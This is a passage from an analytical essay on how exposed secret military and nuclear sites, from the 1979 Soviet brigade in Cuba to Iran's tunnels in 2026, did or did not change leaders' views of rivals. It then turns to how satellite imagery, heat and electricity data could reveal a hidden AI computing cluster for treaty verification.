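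Discussion doesn't seem to remove other biases either. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues ran three large group experiments on several tendencies that can make people more hawkish, including *reactive devaluation*, or thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it. Groups were as susceptible as individuals. Having a leader rather than equal members made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. A president's staff may remember the inspection record when the president forgets it, but these results give reason to doubt that the staff will value it more fairly.

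Leaders may also have to respond to a discovery quickly. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that intuition favors retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought favors diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment that put people under time pressure and a case study of Reagan. A leader who reacts harshly to a photograph within hours might have reacted just as harshly to a dull report with the same deadline. Any test of vividness would therefore need to give people the same amount of time to decide whether they see vivid or dull evidence.

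Much of this evidence comes from ordinary citizens rather than leaders. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public, Kertzer (2022) found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. The public is therefore a better stand-in for leaders than critics assume, though surveys still can't reproduce the experience of a personal betrayal.

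### Pictures from commercial satellites

Governments once had a near monopoly on satellite images and could decide whether to publish what they found. Private analysts can now buy such images and publish them without government permission. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, give the example of Donald Trump, who announced after his 2018 summit with Kim Jong-un that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, news reports carried commercial satellite images showing thirteen hidden North Korean missile bases. The bases may not have violated the summit agreement, but the images made Trump's claim harder to believe.

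Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos ran survey experiments on how commercial satellite images affect support for leaders and their foreign policies. The images could shift public opinion. They also weakened or strengthened the effect of similar information from the government, depending on what they showed. If a private company publishes a picture of a site that a rival has hidden, an administration that accused the rival of hiding it may therefore benefit, while one that vouched for the rival may lose support.

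These experiments are the closest parallel to the exposure of a hidden AI cluster, but they measured what citizens thought of their own government. A voter who saw the pictures of the North Korean bases might have concluded that Trump was naive or dishonest without changing their opinion of Kim. We therefore can't infer from the results how much a picture raises anyone's estimate of the chance that a foreign state is hostile.

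The experiments also do not isolate the effect of vividness, because a commercial satellite image brings new information and comes from a source with less reason to defend the government's policy. Both are good reasons to change one's mind, whether or not the image is vivid.

Public reactions still matter because democratic leaders often consider public opinion when they make foreign policy. If a president has vouched for a rival's good behavior and the rival's secret compound then appears on the evening news, the president has a political reason to respond harshly. The president might do so while privately thinking the rival no more dangerous than before. A historian with only the public record could easily mistake that response for a change of belief. If the intelligence agencies had found the compound first and kept the picture secret, the president could have taken weeks to think about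 it.

Leaders can also misjudge what the public will accept. Kertzer, Joshua Busby and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, found that American foreign policy elites think the public is more isolationist than it is. In a paired experiment, elites also underestimated how much the public responds to cues from international organizations. So if international inspectors reported that a rival had otherwise kept its word, a president might not publicize the report, wrongly assuming that voters wouldn't care.

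Some experiments on secrecy concern the respondents' own government rather than a rival. In *Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force* (2023), Allison Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo asked people about covert interventions abroad. Respondents were more favorable to covert action against democracies than existing theories assume, and even those who most valued transparency saw some benefit in secrecy. People who accept their own government's reasons for secrecy may or may not accept a foreign government's.

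### A photograph against a costly signal

None of these experiments compares the effect of a vivid discovery with that of a costly signal. The Knesset study and Quek's experiments varied the cost of a signal but not how vividly people learned about it. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos used satellite imagery but did not ask respondents to weigh it against a rival's costly restraint. The idea that a photograph of a secret AI cluster would outweigh a record of costly concessions is therefore an inference from the archives and from general psychology.

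A direct test could add a second comparison to the experiment proposed above, in which some people see a photograph of the hidden cluster and others see a line in a table. Within each group, some would read that the rival had earlier accepted limits that a hostile state would probably have refused, and the rest would read that it had made only costless promises. The researchers would then ask separately about the rival's intentions and its resolve. If vividness makes people give less weight to costly signals, the limits should reassure those who saw the photograph less than those who saw the table.

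Such a test would require many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a vividness effect of 0.31 standard deviations, the average Blondé and Girandola found for attitudes, an experimenter needs about 330 participants. If the true effect is 0.17, their estimate without outliers, the experimenter needs about 1,100. Testing whether the photograph weakens the effect of the limits means comparing two effects, and detecting a difference of the same size takes roughly four times as many participants, or between 1,300 and 4,400. The Knesset has only 120 members, so researchers would have to run the experiment on the public and rely on Kertzer's finding that elites usually respond in much the same way.

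## Secret sites that were exposed, and what leaders concluded

Governments have been finding one another's hidden sites for decades, and some of the discoveries left good records of how leaders reacted. Each discovery raises the same five questions: what observers found and how, who took it as proof of hostile intentions, what costlier signals from the rival were available, whose beliefs changed, and what the site turned out to be. The question about beliefs is the hardest to answer, because officials leave more evidence of what they did about a discovery than of what they privately concluded from it.

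### The Soviet brigade in Cuba

In the summer of 1979, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had a combat brigade in Cuba. *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to President Carter* describes vague references to a "brigade" from 1975 onward. In August 1978 the agencies told the president in his daily intelligence brief that a Soviet ground unit might have been training on the island since 1977, but no public crisis followed.

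The search intensified after Brzezinski's staff asked for more information on Cuba in March 1979. According to Time's *The Storm over Cuba*, Brzezinski suspected that the Soviets were doing more there than was visible, partly because some 40,000 Cuban troops were in Africa. On 19 July the CIA secretly concluded that a brigade headquarters existed. According to *Cuban Crisis Mishandled, Insiders and Outsiders Agree*, the main evidence was that eavesdroppers had repeatedly heard Soviet officers and men mention one. In August American surveillance observed the unit on exercise, and intelligence agencies estimated its strength at about 2,600.

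Turner wrote in a memorandum to Carter that nobody had direct evidence of the brigade's mission. If the Soviets had left it behind after the missile crisis of 1962, they had most likely wanted to reassure Castro against an American invasion. If they had sent it in the mid-1970s, it was probably a symbolic reward for Cuban help in Africa. Neither explanation involved an attack on the United States. The historians who later published the memorandum found no sign that Carter had read it.

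Brzezinski saw the brigade as another sign of Soviet expansionism, but Yarhi-Milo found that Carter and Vance were not persuaded. They had costlier signals to consider, and these conflicted. In June Moscow had signed the SALT II treaty, which would have cut each side to 2,250 missiles and bombers, but the year before it had intervened directly in Ethiopia.

On 30 August, Frank Church, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, publicly announced the discovery and demanded that the Soviet troops leave immediately. A week later, according to *Standoff in Cuba*, he said there was "no likelihood whatever" of the Senate passing SALT II while they stayed. Carter and Vance then said publicly that the status quo was unacceptable, though they also pointed out that the brigade had no means of reaching the United States. At the bottom of Brzezinski's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant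 for National Security Affairs*, Carter told him to tone down any anti-Soviet rhetoric.

Carter had called the status quo unacceptable, which limited his options over a unit he did not consider dangerous. On 17 September he told the National Security Council that the American people would give his administration at most a couple of weeks to act. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a National Security Council Meeting* also records that the number of Soviet troops had not changed much since the mid-1960s. Even so, the participants left with a list of twelve possible responses, including a larger defense budget, draft registration and a delay to the Senate's vote on SALT. Vance wanted to treat the brigade as a political problem and solve it in Cuba. Brzezinski and the secretary of defense, Harold Brown, also wanted to respond to Soviet and Cuban military activity elsewhere.

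Vance put the American case to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, later that month. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that construction at the site had increased in 1975 and 1976 and that joint training with Cuban troops had then stopped. Gromyko answered that the unit was a training center and had been there for 17 years. He said that by American logic, a change in the width of Soviet soldiers' trousers would prove that the situation was new. He also said that Soviet leaders were asking themselves whether Washington had invented the affair. In a written reply to Carter, published by the Wilson Center, Moscow advised him to "drop this version."

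In a televised address on 1 October, published as *Soviet Troops in Cuba* (1979), Carter said the brigade presented "no direct threat to us" but was still a serious matter. He said it had been in Cuba since the mid-1970s or possibly earlier. Yarhi-Milo reports that the panic in Washington subsided when officials realized the brigade had been there since 1962. In his memorandum, however, Turner thought the data were not enough to determine when it had arrived.

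Whichever of these dates is right, the brigade was old, which made it much weaker evidence about Soviet plans, and almost no evidence if it was left over from 1962. Much of the alarm came from treating the date of discovery as the date of arrival. A combat unit that had landed in July 1979, a month after the SALT signing, would have been disturbing evidence about those plans.

There is little evidence that the brigade changed anyone's estimate of Soviet intentions. Brzezinski had already made up his mind, and Carter and the secretary of state did not agree with him until the invasion of Afghanistan, if at all. But Turner, in *The stupidity of "intelligence"*, called the mishandled report the most serious intelligence failure of his tenure, worse than failing to predict the fall of the Shah of Iran, because it helped to scuttle SALT II. Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate only after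 the invasion, so we can't tell how much the brigade contributed to its failure.

### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri. In 1994 North Korea had agreed to freeze its plutonium program at Yongbyon, and it had shut down a working reactor there while inspectors watched. The shutdown was a costly signal, but a secret replacement would have made it nearly worthless as evidence of good intentions.

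The suspicion reached the public through press reports, which Quinones, in *North Korea's Underground Construction*, blamed on deliberate leaks by intelligence officials who wanted to influence American policy. He had been the State Department's desk officer for North Korea and knew from many visits that the country puts all kinds of things underground. If he was right about the construction, a large excavation was weak evidence of a reactor, because North Korea would have dug many tunnels whether or not it was cheating.

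Quinones wanted an inspection before anyone drew conclusions. The State Department asked for one, but twelve hours of talks in Pyongyang in November 1998 failed to secure it, as the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* reported. The North Koreans said the site was for storing food and that a visit would cost $300 million. They dropped the fee in March 1999. In return, according to the Arms Control Association, the United States offered a pilot program for growing potatoes and continued to send food aid, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* puts the food North Korea received after the inspection at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million.

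North Korea may have earned roughly its original asking price for access to empty tunnels. Nobody has shown that it dug them for that purpose. But a government that can sell access to a suspicious site has less reason to clear up the suspicion quickly, so its refusal to let inspectors in is weaker evidence that it has something to hide.

Fourteen Americans visited in May 1999 and found an unfinished tunnel complex, almost all of it bare rock. According to a summary by FAS (the Federation of American Scientists), the US report concluded that the complex's size and layout made it unsuitable for a Yongbyon-type reactor. *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999) quotes the State Department's spokesman as adding that construction had not reached the stage at which anyone would expect to see equipment. The lack of machinery therefore showed very little.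 The shape of the tunnels was better evidence, because North Korea could have removed machinery during the months of negotiation but could not easily have changed the tunnels' shape.

A second team visited the site in May 2000 and found it unchanged, according to the U.S. State Department's *Text* (2000). Critics replied that North Korea could still convert it later. The public exchanges were mostly about access and payment, and they reveal little about whether President Bill Clinton changed his view of North Korea's plans when the suspicion arose or when the inspectors dispelled it.

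The result should not have reassured him much. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, using plutonium from Yongbyon, the site everyone already knew about.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

Some alarming discoveries were real. In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let each superpower build early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors toward incoming warheads. This one was about 450 miles from the nearest border and faced northeast, across almost 3,000 miles of Soviet territory. American analysts concluded that Moscow must have planned it at least five years earlier, "at the very height of detente," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue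 Symbol*.

The political reaction was quick. On 5 August 1983, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* called the radar a treaty violation and criticized the Reagan administration for being "strangely silent" about it. Some experts thought the radar's location and direction meant that the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide missile defense. The administration took longer, calling the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and a definite one in February 1985, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

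Moscow claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in an internal note the Soviet official Katayev (1986) conceded that it violated the treaty because its antenna faced inland. He wrote that it faced that way to cover the northeastern direction from which missiles might come. The Americans were right that the radar broke the treaty, but those who inferred a plan for a nationwide missile defense were probably wrong. Watching for incoming missiles is the job of an early-warning radar, and the nationwide defense never appeared.

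In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the station was an "open violation" of the treaty. He also compared its size to the Egyptian pyramids, according to the Los Angeles Times' report on the speech, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

In the worked example above, a secret site was much stronger evidence against a state that had signed an agreement than against one that had not. By that reasoning, the Krasnoyarsk radar was strong evidence against the Soviet Union, but Reagan was already so suspicious that it could not make him much more so. He had called the Soviet Union an evil empire four months before the satellite found the radar, and Soviet troops had been fighting in Afghanistan for more than three years.

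The radar was still in dispute during Reagan's last months in office. A Pentagon-led study of how to respond was not due until 1 November 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that Moscow had offered to dismantle the station if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, but the offer had not ended the dispute. By then, Reagan had said in Moscow that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. Whether the costly concessions or his friendship with Gorbachev did more to persuade him, the ten-story radar still standing in Siberia in violation of the treaty did not prevent him from changing his mind about Soviet intentions.

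### Iran's plant at Fordow

On 25 September 2009, the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that Iran had been building a secret uranium enrichment plant near the city of Qom. The plant later became known as Fordow. The American government had been watching it for several years before the announcement.

American officials had looked for a secret enrichment plant in Iran because they expected one. International inspectors were already visiting Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, and would notice an attempt to make bomb material there, so an Iranian government that wanted a bomb would need a second plant. "And not surprisingly, we found one," an official said in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). During 2009 the evidence gave American officials high confidence that the plant was for enrichment,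 and that summer they began working with Britain and France on how to disclose it. Meanwhile Iran learned that the plant was no longer secret. In September it sent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a vague letter about a pilot plant, and the three governments publicly disclosed the site within days.

The Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* quotes Barack Obama as saying that the size and configuration of the Fordow plant were "inconsistent with a peaceful program." The argument from size is good. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while Natanz had room for 54,000, which is roughly what a power reactor needs. So Fordow was too small to fuel a reactor, but it could have made enough material for one or two bombs a year. Secrecy alone would have been weaker evidence, because a country that fears air strikes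 might also hide a peaceful plant.

The intelligence agencies reacted more calmly than the politicians. In 2007 they had judged that Iran stopped its nuclear weapons program in 2003. According to the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, prepared for officials to use with the press, the agencies stood by that judgment despite Fordow. They also believed that Iran's civilian atomic agency ran the plant, although it was on a military base.

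Obama and the agencies can both be right. Officials at the White House briefing said the plant would give Iran "an option" of making weapons-grade uranium unnoticed. A government may want that option without having decided to use it, which would make it opportunistic in Yarhi-Milo's sense. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, similarly said on television that the indications were strong but that Iran's intention to make weapons-grade uranium at the plant was not yet proven, according to Fox News' *U.S. officials found clues revealing Iran nuclear site*.

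Iran had also provided costlier evidence by keeping Natanz running for three years in defiance of the UN Security Council and its sanctions. This showed great determination to enrich uranium, whether for power stations, national pride or a bomb.

Obama already knew about the Fordow plant when he disclosed it, so the disclosure can't have changed his mind that day. It was aimed at other people. American officials said they had always meant to reveal the plant once they had the strongest possible case, and they did so a week before talks with Iran. Obama told Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, about it at a meeting that week. He did not discuss it with China's president, Hu Jintao, according to ABC News' *Obama, Sarkozy and Brown Unite Against Iran*. Medvedev said that week that sanctions might be needed, but the officials would not say whether he had already heard about Fordow. Russia and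 China both voted for tougher sanctions the following June. The disclosure is therefore more likely to have changed beliefs in Moscow and Beijing than in Washington, though the Russian and Chinese votes may have owed more to bargaining.

Fordow turned out to be what the Americans had said it was. Iran went on to enrich uranium there to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, and the United States bombed the site in June 2025. But in all that time, American intelligence did not conclude that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

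### The dispute over Iran in 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. She also warned that Iranians were discussing nuclear weapons more openly, and that Iran held more enriched uranium than any other country without nuclear weapons ever had.

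When a reporter reminded President Trump on 17 June of what Gabbard had said, he replied that he didn't care and that he thought Iran had been very close to having a weapon. Three days later he said she and the intelligence agencies were wrong. He cited the amount of material Iran had gathered, which he thought would let it have a weapon within weeks or months.

Gabbard and Trump were partly answering different questions. Her main point was that Khamenei had not decided to build a weapon, while his was that Iran would need little time to build one. On 19 June Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that Iran had everything it needed for a weapon except a decision by the supreme leader. The next day, Gabbard said that Iran could produce one within weeks to months if it chose to finish the work. In those statements, at least, the two sides seem to have agreed that Iran could build a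 bomb but had not yet decided to.

This reverses the usual pattern in the archives Yarhi-Milo studied, where agencies inferred intentions from hardware and leaders rarely did. Here the president relied on the stockpile, while the agencies looked for an order. Neither relied on a newly exposed site. The IAEA had been publishing the size of Iran's uranium stockpile, in kilograms, in its regular reports, a very pallid source. The figures may not have changed Trump's mind, though. He was days away from ordering an attack and may have picked whatever evidence best justified a decision he had already made.

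After the attack, officials argued about Iran's capabilities. Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment plants. Three days later, a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency report estimated that the strikes had delayed the program by only a few months, and the Pentagon then settled on one to two years. Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, argues that this uncertainty now protects Iran better than granite does, because nobody can be sure another strike would succeed.

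### Iran in the war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei. Trump said he had come to think during negotiations that Iran was going to attack first. Senator Mark Warner, whom the secretary of state had briefed, said there was no evidence that Iran was about to attack the United States. After a truce, the fighting resumed on 8 July.

That month American intelligence reportedly reached a much darker view of Iran's plans. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) describes an assessment that Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, wants a nuclear warhead that could fit on a long-range missile. Officials told the Washington Post that the agencies also judged American strikes unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military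 Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

This appears to be the largest change in the agencies' view of Iran's intentions since 2007, but it should not be attributed to the discovery of a secret site. In sixteen months, Iran had been through two bombing campaigns and had lost and replaced its leader. Iran may have changed its plans, in which case the agencies could have been right both times.

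Two underground sites have dominated the debate since then. Pickaxe Mountain is a tunnel complex near Natanz, up to 100 meters deep. Its existence is no secret, since Iran has spoken of nuclear-related work there since 2020, but the IAEA can't get in. The United States and Israel believe that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there after the strikes of June 2025, according to Croucher. Israel National News' *US Assessment* (2026), citing CNN, reported in September that American officials think the site is meant to shelter the nuclear program. In the same week, Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time.

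Trump said in November that a strike on Pickaxe Mountain would be "not a big deal" and would take less than an hour. On 26 November he said the United States would "absolutely" hit the site in any new campaign, although it had not recently seen "any real activity" there. If he meant that, the threat did not depend on new pictures.

The other site came to light that same week, when the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, published satellite images of tunnels near Behjatabad, exactly halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, reports that the images show at least four tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and a perimeter wall. The institute said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research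 Institute thought the place looked like a missile base, but said it was too early to tell.

Visible work at Behjatabad began in December 2025, six months after the first American bombing. By then, any Iranian government would have wanted to put its valuable equipment underground, whether it was building a bomb, storing missiles or only hoping to survive the next attack. The tunnels are therefore poor evidence of which purpose Iran had, and their location halfway between two nuclear sites is weaker evidence than it might seem. Inspectors could learn more from the size and layout of the rooms, as they did at Kumchang-ri, but the war has made a visit unlikely.

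### China's missile silos and the outside analysts

Private analysts had exposed secret sites before Behjatabad. In 2021 outside researchers studying commercial images found two large fields of missile silos under construction in western China. They announced one in June, and the Federation of American Scientists revealed the other, with more than 100 silos, the following month. Days later, other analysts spotted new underground facilities at a Chinese nuclear test site.

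US Strategic Command, which controls America's nuclear weapons, all but confirmed the second silo field on Twitter. It added that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along, which suggests that the discovery had not changed its view. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, writing in Good Authority that summer, thought the command had probably known about the silos long before. They suggested that it may have kept quiet to protect its sources, or that Washington may have wanted to avoid public pressure for a tougher line on China. Once outsiders had published the pictures, the command could confirm them without revealing its own methods.

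China may also have wanted people to see the silos. Some analysts suspected a shell game, in which China would move a smaller number of missiles among the silos to keep an attacker from knowing which ones to hit. If so, the fields were partly a signal, and counting the silos would exaggerate the size of the arsenal. The Pentagon reported in 2023 that China had finished three fields, with at least 300 silos in total, and had put missiles in some of them.

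Hundreds of silos cost a great deal, but a government that feared losing its small arsenal to a surprise attack might pay for them as readily as one that hoped to coerce its neighbors, so the expense is weak evidence of their purpose. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is closer to cheap talk, so leaders had few costly signals to reassure them. It is hard to find a leader who publicly said the photographs changed their view of China's aims, as Carter said the invasion of Afghanistan changed his view of the Soviet Union's.

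The main political effect of outside analysts is to give leaders less time before they must respond publicly. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, which fell in the middle of an election campaign, the Kennedy administration kept its discovery of the missiles secret for the first few days and could argue about them in private. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos point out that a modern president may not have that time. One company, Planet, operates more than 200 satellites and claims to photograph all the land on Earth daily. When analysts publish an image, a leader must respond before intelligence agencies have agreed on what it shows, and may face pressure to be confrontational.

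Exposure by outsiders can also spoil a quiet understanding between rivals. Governments sometimes use covert moves to communicate with each other without arousing their publics, in a space Austin Carson calls the "backstage." Commercial images leave governments less room to communicate this way.

This problem predates commercial satellites. Church needed only a briefing and a press conference to take control of the Cuban brigade issue away from Carter. More people can now do what he did, and they don't need access to secrets.

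### Attention and belief

The table compares what each exposure set in motion with what is known about the leader's own opinion.

| Site | Who already knew or suspected | What the exposure set in motion | Change in the American leader's view of the rival's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban brigade, 1979 | Intelligence agencies, from 1978 | A crisis that endangered SALT II | None in Carter or Vance |
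| Kumchang-ri, 1998 | Intelligence agencies | Months of bargaining and two inspections | Little evidence either way |
| Krasnoyarsk, 1983 | Nobody in Washington before that July | A treaty dispute that outlasted Reagan's presidency | None visible, and his view later softened |
| Fordow, 2009 | The US, British and French governments | An IAEA investigation and a drive for sanctions | None that day, because Obama already knew |
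| Chinese silos, 2021 | Probably Strategic Command | Official confirmation and public debate | Little evidence either way |

Each of these exposures forced governments to deal with the site, but there is no well-documented case of one convincing a leader that the rival was hostile. Carter's conduct in September 1979 shows how far a president's public response can differ from his private beliefs. His public statements that month could have led readers to conclude that the Soviet brigade in Cuba had transformed his opinion of Moscow.

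The brigade case also allows a rough comparison of the effects of private and public knowledge. In August 1978 the agencies told the president that a Soviet unit might be training in Cuba, and little happened. A year later a senator told the public, and the treaty was in danger. The comparison isn't perfect, because the evidence had improved in between. But the same thing happened with Fordow, where several years of quiet surveillance were followed by an uproar within hours of the announcement.

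These cases are a biased sample, however, because people remember the exposures that caused alarm, and those that nobody reacted to don't become case studies. We therefore can't conclude from them that exposure usually puts an issue on the agenda. To find out how often it does, a researcher would have to start from a full list of exposures, perhaps every suspicious site that a few imagery groups published in a decade, and count how many led to an official response.

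The same bias should make changes of belief look more common than they are, since a site that shocked a leader would probably have become famous. Their absence from these five cases is therefore more significant. But five cases are very few, and only the records on Cuba show a president and his advisers arguing in private. Clinton or Obama may have reacted to a photograph in ways that no available document shows.

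Another reason the leaders' judgments did not change is that most of them already distrusted the rival. For Reagan, Obama and Trump, a new site could only confirm what they thought. Carter is the exception, but the unit discovered in his case turned out to have been there for years. None of these cases shows how a leader who trusts a rival responds to a new and unmistakable breach of a promise. The closest parallels are still Chamberlain in March 1939 and Carter after the invasion of Afghanistan, and in both cases the rival had sent an army across a border.

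## What surveillance can reveal about a hidden AI cluster

Some of the sites in the historical cases had features that hinted at their use, such as the direction the radar near Krasnoyarsk faced and the size of the plant at Fordow, which was too small to fuel a power station. An AI cluster offers fewer such clues, because the same chips can run a chatbot for schoolchildren or a search for weaknesses in another country's power grid. A leader can learn a good deal about a cluster's size from surveillance, but much less about its purpose.

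### Size and power

Most ways of finding a cluster depend on the electricity it uses or the heat it gives off, so large clusters are easier to find. The usual rule of thumb is about 1 megawatt for every 1,000 H100s, but estimates that include more of the cooling and networking equipment are higher. For 100,000 H100s, the figures in Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) imply 160 megawatts, rather than the 130 given earlier. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser expect 150 to 200 in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). So an analyst who knew a site's power exactly could still be wrong about the number of chips by a factor of two.

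The table's data center counts come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who took them from a 2023 study. The counts are probably too low because that study missed many Chinese and corporate sites.

| Cluster | Approximate power | Ordinary data centers worldwide above that power | What an observer could see outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | 10,000 to 30,000 | A container's worth of equipment with ordinary air conditioning |
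| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant |
| 100,000 H100s | 130 megawatts | No estimate | An industrial campus with its own substation |

A steady load of 1 megawatt could come from any of thousands of data centers, or from a cold store or a telephone exchange. Far fewer sites draw 10 megawatts, and at that scale the cooling equipment starts to look unusual for the size of the building. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

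### Satellite pictures

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's analysts recognize an AI data center by its combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They usually get a rough location first from a news story, a company announcement or a permit, then search images of the area. After the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched Madison County, found a large patch of cleared land and matched the buildings there to a known Amazon site in Indiana.

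By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it had found held 46% (plausible range 30% to 79%) of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 15% in November 2025. But nobody was trying to hide most of these sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's project, recommends satellite images for following construction at a known site but describes them as poorly suited to finding one from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic.

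The best public evidence on which data centers surveillance misses comes from an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They therefore treat 10 megawatts as the limit of reliable detection, but warn that the number depends on this one study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also applies only if the owner hasn't tried to hide the data center. If the owner has, Koopmanschap and Barten think observers can't rule out even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

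False alarms could be a bigger problem than misses. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. If a classifier found ten real hidden clusters but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of these buildings, it would flag about 5,900 buildings, and roughly one flag in 600 would be right. Analysts would need other evidence to narrow the list before anyone showed a picture to a president.

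Once analysts have identified the right building, they can estimate its power by counting and measuring its cooling fans. Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its estimate for a Google building in Omaha almost exactly matched the cooling capacity in a permit. But at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, the group mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building that size.

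Estimating computing from power adds another error, because some chips do much more work per megawatt than others. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the Omaha site at 237 megawatts and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, about 1.8 times as much computing per megawatt. If Epoch AI's projection for 2028 is right, Omaha will then get almost five times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger does now. An analyst who guessed wrong about the chips inside a hidden site could therefore judge a rival to be several times stronger or weaker than it is.

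Pictures are good at exposing false claims about things visible from above. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center at Ajman were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in a picture taken 18 days earlier. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, aerial photographs revealed 35 gas turbines when the company had been offered permits for 15. This kind of monitoring would suit an agreement that limited buildings, turbines or cooling towers, but not one that limited what a government did with its chips.

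### Heat and electricity

Analysts can often tell whether a site is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI relied on the colored smears that moving fan blades leave in satellite pictures, water vapor above the cooling towers and, for one building, the cars parked outside. Infrared cameras can also show a site's heat. SatVu, which sells infrared images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that these images often reveal a data center starting up days or weeks before any public announcement.

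However, heat is poor evidence of what the machines are doing. Cryptocurrency mines, like AI clusters, turn large amounts of electricity into heat around the clock. SatVu (2025) released an image of a bitcoin mine in Texas to advertise its view of activity inside a "data centre." Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts.

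Electricity records can help find smaller sites. Parshall calculates that just 16 H100s, with their cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. A cluster in constant use draws steady power through the night, when most businesses use much less. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 6 had a load nearly as steady as a cluster's.

That is less than 1%, but the United States has about 492,000 buildings of that size. If the sample were typical, some 3,700 of them would be false alarms. A national model of the building stock, which Parshall also used, implies fewer than ten. The sample was not representative and the model may leave out unusual buildings, so nobody knows how many buildings would be flagged.

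Utilities have found loads this small before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at as many as 4,000 sites, each using about as much as 16 H100s. The provincial utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%. But the utility was searching its own network, and a foreign intelligence agency would need an agreement or a spy to get the same data.

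With a meter at the site, inspectors might also learn what kind of work the chips are doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a detector that distinguishes training a model from running a finished one by the rhythm of the power use. They tested it on simulated data, and some other loads look like training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had earlier judged this kind of classification likely difficult against a well-resourced state. Even a perfect detector would show only that someone was training a model, not which model or why.

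### Clusters under the sea

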